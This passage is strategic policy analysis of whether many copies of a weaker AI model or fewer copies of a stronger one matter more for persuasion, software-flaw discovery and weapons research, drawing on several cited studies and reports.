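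In **persuasion**, it isn't clear whether volume or model quality matters more. Fogelson and colleagues say rhetorical persuasiveness could turn out to be either bounded or unbounded. No experiment seems to have compared many messages from a weaker model with fewer from a stronger one. People have limited attention, so beyond some point ten times as many messages won't reach ten times as many people. Running more copies may still help a follower hold separate conversations with millions of people. When the target is a single minister or general, there are no extra conversations to hold, so a better model might have the advantage. Speed matters when a campaign has to answer breaking news.

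Volume, peak ability and speed all matter in **finding and fixing software flaws**. A follower can divide a large codebase among many copies, and Fogelson and colleagues list the number of targets and the speed of an attack among the quantities that may have no upper limit. Anthropic reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, which suggests that peak ability is especially important. However, Anthropic doesn't say what an older model would have found with the same compute.

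Extra copies are also more useful to a follower for attacking neglected systems than for protecting its own from a better model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the follower's model can find 90 of them with enough attempts. To attack the program, the follower needs only one of those 90 that the leader hasn't fixed. If the follower is defending the program, it can fix all 90, but the leader can still get in through any of the other ten. Parrack's several defenders for every attacker therefore help only against flaws that the defenders' model can find.

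For **weapons research**, peak ability probably matters most at the design stage, but there are no public measurements of this, only arguments and analogies. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and thinks a government could deploy a new ability in autonomous targeting or drone coordination within weeks. In Tadepalli's model, one research step that the AI can't do holds up all the others, which suggests why more copies may not make up for a weaker AI. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

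After the design stage, weapons need physical tests, factories and materials, which neither a better model nor more copies can supply directly. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that some dangerous abilities have a threshold beyond which further improvement adds little to the harm. If a weapon requires only a model that has reached such a threshold, the leader's advantage lasts until the follower's model reaches it.
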